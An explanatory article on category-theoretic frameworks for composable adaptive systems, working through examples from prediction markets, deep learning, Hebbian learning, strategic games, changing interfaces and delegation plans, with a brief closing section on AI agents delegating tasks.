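In their earlier framework for "open energy-driven systems", Matteo Capucci, Owen Lynch and Spivak had already observed that mechanics and gradient descent both convert gradients into changes. Spivak explains that neither framework contains the other. The earlier one runs in continuous time and allows curved state spaces, such as the surface of a sphere. The 2026 framework runs in discrete steps and currently needs flat parameter spaces, but its boxes have inputs as well as outputs. Where the two overlap, they start from the same data, and a continuous rate of change in the earlier framework becomes a single step in the 2026 one.

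Many training methods give weights momentum, so that past gradients affect later steps. Spivak expects that applying the second integrator to a neural network may produce a method of this type, but the paper does not work this out. The wave column suggests that the integrator would need some friction to be useful for training, since without it the weights could keep swinging past a good solution. Spivak defines a damping term that removes a fraction of the momentum at each step, but does not use it in any of the paper's examples.

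## Which other adaptive systems fit, and where does the framework stop?

Few update rules are known to survive composition. *When you light up, I light up*, a Topos Institute post from October 2022, lists four known examples apart from degenerate ones: deep learning, prediction markets, strategic games and Hebbian learning (a model of how connections between neurons strengthen).

### Strategic games

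Shapiro worked out the games example after talking with Matteo Capucci and Riu Rodriguez Sakamoto, who study games at the University of Strathclyde. In Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022), he describes a player who puts a weight on each of their strategies. After every round, the player learns the payoff of the chosen move and the payoff each other available move would have earned. A strategy's new weight is proportional to the value of the payoff it would have earned. If two strategies would have earned 3 and 1, and the player takes payoffs at face value, their new weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

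To treat two players as one, Shapiro pairs their strategies and multiplies the values. Suppose a second player, in an unrelated game, has two strategies that would have earned 2 and 3, so their weights are 2/5 and 3/5. The first player's values are 3 and 1, so the four pairs have values of 6, 9, 2 and 3. These add up to 20, which gives the pairs weights of 0.3, 0.45, 0.1 and 0.15. Each is the product of the two separate weights, as the composition condition requires.

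In most games, though, each player's payoff depends on what the other does. In one prisoner's dilemma, the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The full table has eight payoffs, two for each of the four outcomes. If both players cooperated, each learns their own payoff and what they would have earned by defecting alone, but neither learns what would have happened if both had defected. Together they receive only four of the eight payoffs, so they can't rebuild the table.

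That breaks the 2022 definition, which requires the interface of a joint game to be equivalent to the two players' interfaces side by side, with nothing lost in either direction. Shapiro drops the requirement and calls the result a "relaxed" dynamic monoidal category. Capucci uses the name "Nashator" for the map that picks out each player's part of the table, because game theorists look for Nash equilibria in such tables.

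Shapiro concludes that updates still match under the relaxed definition, but his formulas seem to support this only when the payoffs are independent. In the dilemma, each player compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting and puts a weight of 5/8 on defecting, so the chance that both cooperate next time is 9/64, or about 0.14. A single player who controls both sides compares the four pairs, whose values are 9, 0, 0 and 1, and puts a weight of 0.9 on both cooperating. This calculation is not in the post. A game theorist would expect a gap, since two people who respond to each other do not behave like one person who controls both sides.

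### Hebbian learning

The psychologist Donald Hebb's theory is usually summarized as "cells that fire together, wire together". If neuron i fires just after neuron j, then i strengthens its connection to j. In Topos Institute's version there are N channels, and each outputs its current value and its previous one. A table of weights W records how much each channel listens to each of the others. Channel i hears the manager's message plus the sum of all the channels' current outputs, weighted by i's row of the table. The weights then change by this rule:

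new W_ij = β × (W_ij + α × W_ij × current output of i × previous output of j)

Here α is a learning rate and β is a regularization term that rescales every weight. With α = 0.1, β = 1 and W_ij = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.8 if i outputs 2 now and j output 3 a moment ago. If the two outputs had opposite signs, the weight would fall to 0.2.

The post explains the second W_ij in the formula by saying that i can only reward j for agreeing if i could hear j. This factor also makes composition work, though the post omits the check, calling it straightforward. When two arrangements are nested, their weights add because the channel receives both contributions. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and the same outputs as before, updating separately multiplies each weight by 1.6, giving 0.8 + 0.48 = 1.28. Updating the combined weight gives the same result, 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. A simpler Hebbian rule, without the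 second W_ij, would add 0.6 to any weight, so the separate weights would total 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, while the combined weight would be only 1.4.

The drawback is that a weight of zero stays at zero, so channels that start with no connection never form one. The post uses this in a variant where each channel gives itself zero weight, which prevents "an echo-chamber of one".

A larger restriction is that the manager must receive every worker's output unchanged. The post says that the first attempts gave the manager a summary, as in the market and in deep learning, but that composition required dropping this. In the sums above, the two weights grew by the same factor only because both levels received the same outputs. If one level received an average instead, its weights would usually grow by a different factor, which suggests why summaries had to go. So the construction can't describe someone who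 reads an institute's website, learns something from it and comes to pay more attention to the institute as a whole. The post leaves open whether a larger set of states would fix this.

### A recipe based on derivatives

Finding examples one at a time is slow, so Jarvis looked for ingredients that would always produce one. Her answer is a reverse derivative category, in which every function f from A to B comes with a second function that takes an element of A and some feedback in B and returns feedback in A. This second function must obey the usual rules of calculus, including the chain rule.

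Each state in her recipe consists of a parameter space, the current parameter values, a function that uses the parameters, and a rule called "move", which takes the current values and the feedback and returns the next values. Neural networks are the case where the parameters are real numbers and the rule changes them in small steps. Because the rule is part of the state, two boxes that learn in different ways can be joined. For example, a layer that clips its own gradient can be joined to one that doesn't, and the joined box applies each layer's rule to that layer's parameters.

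The numbers don't have to be real numbers, either. Jarvis's main example uses polynomials of the kind taught in school, with coefficients from any number system that has addition and multiplication. One such system contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Multiplication is then AND, addition is exclusive OR, and the functions are logic circuits. Suppose a box computes mx, where x is the input and the parameter m is 0. An input of 1 gives 0, but the target is 1, so the feedback is 1. The parameter's share of the feedback is x × 1 = 1. Adding this to m gives 1, so the box now outputs the target, 1, for that input.

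Jarvis wrote in January 2024 that a forthcoming paper would set out a more general construction, but none seems to have appeared. Spivak's June 2026 paper adds water tanks, electrical circuits and a predator–prey model to the examples in the same setting. Topos Institute reported in 2022 that it was implementing the deep learning example in a software package called AlgebraicDynamics and hoped to add Hebbian learning and prediction markets.

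### Interfaces that change

In all of these examples the interfaces are fixed. In his February 2026 paper, Spivak replaces each interface with a "polynomial tree". Each node holds an interface, and each possible exchange (an output and the input that came back) has a branch that leads to the next interface. The log-in program described earlier starts at y^2 + 1. A successful log-in leads to an interface that offers queries, changes to stored data and logging out, while a failed one leads back to y^2 + 1.

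Spivak's biological example is a stem cell that outputs some concentration of growth factor and has three receptors that each detect a concentration. If L is the set of concentration levels, the cell's interface is L y^(L^3). A strong signal at the first receptor can turn the cell into a neuron with one receptor, whose interface is L y^L. A strong signal at the second makes the cell grow without changing its interface. A strong signal at the third kills the cell, and its interface becomes 0, which has no outputs.

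Three of these cells can form an organ whose interface stays L y^L. At first the wiring has to turn one signal from outside into nine, one for each receptor. If a cell becomes a neuron, only seven receptors remain, so the wiring has to change. A map between polynomial trees contains a suitable wiring for every possible history.

When one cell dies, its interface becomes 0. Placing any interface beside 0 gives 0, so the three cells together have no outputs and the organ stops. Giving the dead cell the interface y, which carries no information, would let the other two keep working.

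Spivak also suggests a use in training image generators. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Tero Karras and colleagues showed in 2018 that the generator can start with small, coarse images and move to larger ones on a fixed schedule. Spivak would instead keep the generator at its current resolution until the gradient it receives as feedback falls below a threshold, then give it an interface with more pixels. This could save computation on resolutions the generator has already learned and stop it from growing too early. Spivak calls the example speculative and has not implemented it. However, a small gradient can also mean that training has stalled.

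Arrangements between trees can have states and be joined, as in Org. Spivak leaves the search for dynamic structures with changing interfaces to future work. A market whose members come and go would be a natural candidate.

### Plans that don't consult everyone

An arrangement in Org consults every subordinate exactly once per round. Real managers consult only some people, and often choose whom to ask next after hearing the first answers. Libkind and Spivak (2024), in *Dynamic task delegation for hierarchical agents*, proposed arrangements whose states are plans of this kind. A plan is a flowchart in which the outcome of each task determines the next, and it must finish after finitely many steps.

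In one of their examples, a manager needs a 0 or a 1 and has three subordinates, Alice, Bob and Carmen. The manager asks Alice and Bob first. If they agree, the manager uses their answer, and if they don't, Carmen decides. The plan changes with use. After Carmen breaks a tie, Alice becomes the tie-breaker, and after Alice breaks one, Bob does. A plan with more states could let the manager record how good past answers were and learn whom to ask first. Plans would also let subordinates take several steps while their manager takes one, which Shapiro and Spivak had left for later.

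*Dynamic task delegation for hierarchical agents* contained an error, and Libkind withdrew it on 26 November 2024, less than seven weeks after posting it. No corrected version seems to have replaced it, so its theorems can't be treated as established.

Topos Institute's *Neural wiring diagrams for message passing in multiscale organizations* (2024) traces the error, in a footnote, to plans in which subordinates can work at the same time, because such plans do not nest properly. In a small example not from the footnote, one plan has steps a1 and a2 in its first stage and a3 in its second. Another has b1 in its first stage, and b2 and b3 in its second. If the plans run in step without regard to stages, they take three rounds: a1 with b1, a2 with b2, and a3 with b3. If neither plan starts its second stage until both have finished their first, they take four: a1 with b1, a2 alone, a3 with b2,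 and b3 alone. The composition condition is meant to rule out this dependence on whether stages are treated as units.

Plans that use one subordinate at a time avoid the problem. The mathematics in the post needs only these plans, so it still stands, according to the footnote. The tie-breaker plan is safe too if the manager asks Alice and then Bob. The post shows how to draw some of these plans as wiring diagrams in which no two boxes run at once. The simplest diagrams give plans that never change. Adding feedback wires gives the plan a state, which is the set of values on those wires.

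### Running one system on another

*Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* also defines maps from one dynamic structure to another. Shapiro and Spivak interpret such a map as a way to run the first structure using the second. The map translates the first structure's outputs into outputs of the second, translates the second's inputs into inputs of the first, and assigns each state of the first a state of the second. It has to respect action, update and composition.

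The weights introduced at the start, which multiply when joined and square after every round, are a simple example. If all the weights are positive, each can be replaced with its base-2 logarithm. The new weights add when joined and double after every round. Weights of 4 and 8 join to make 32, which squares to 1,024. Their logarithms, 2 and 3, join to make 5, which doubles to 10, the logarithm of 1,024. A system that only adds and doubles can therefore reproduce the results of one that multiplies and squares.

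Shapiro and Spivak hope to prove that some structure of interest can be run by another that is already well understood, so that knowledge of the second could be applied to the first. For example, if a learning system could run on a prediction market, we might learn something about the learning system from the market's limit on total loss. They have no such theorem yet for two systems used in practice. The structure of infinite trees from the deep learning case can run any other structure of the same kind with the same interface, but only by listing everything the other structure could ever do.

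### Organizations and AI systems

Topos Institute provides a checklist, which it calls "a kind of bureaucracy", for describing an organization this way. It covers what each worker can output and receive, what a manager gets from the workers, what the workers hear from one another and from management, and how all of this changes. The table applies most of the checklist to the four known examples.

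| System | What the manager hears | What the workers hear | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | The average forecast, weighted by trust | The outcome | Trust in each worker |
| Deep learning | The result of the layer's function | Their share of the gradient | The layer's parameters |
| Hebbian learning | Everything the workers output | The manager's message and a weighted sum of the workers' outputs | How much the workers listen to one another |
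| Strategic games | The position after the player's move | What each available move would have paid | The weights on the player's strategies |

Because of the composition condition, we must also ask whether a team can be treated as one member of a larger group. In the market it can, even though the team reports only one forecast. In the Hebbian case, a team must pass on all its members' outputs, so an organization whose managers rely on summaries would need a different model.

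The same questions arise when AI agents hand tasks to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper from Google, argues that delegation must become less ad hoc and brittle and proposes a framework that includes clear roles, reputation and trust. The prediction market suggests one precise way to handle reputation, for teams as well as single agents, as long as the agents report probabilities and later learn what happened. But in many delegated tasks, such as booking a flight or writing a program, the agent doesn't report a probability for the rule to reward.

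In *Structure and Dynamics of Working Language*, a 2022 Topos Institute grant proposal, Spivak planned to model interacting systems that learn, predict and control, and to develop further applications of dynamic operads. Shapiro and Spivak's paper reports no experiment on a real organization or AI system, and it offers no guarantee that a system fitting its definition is safe.
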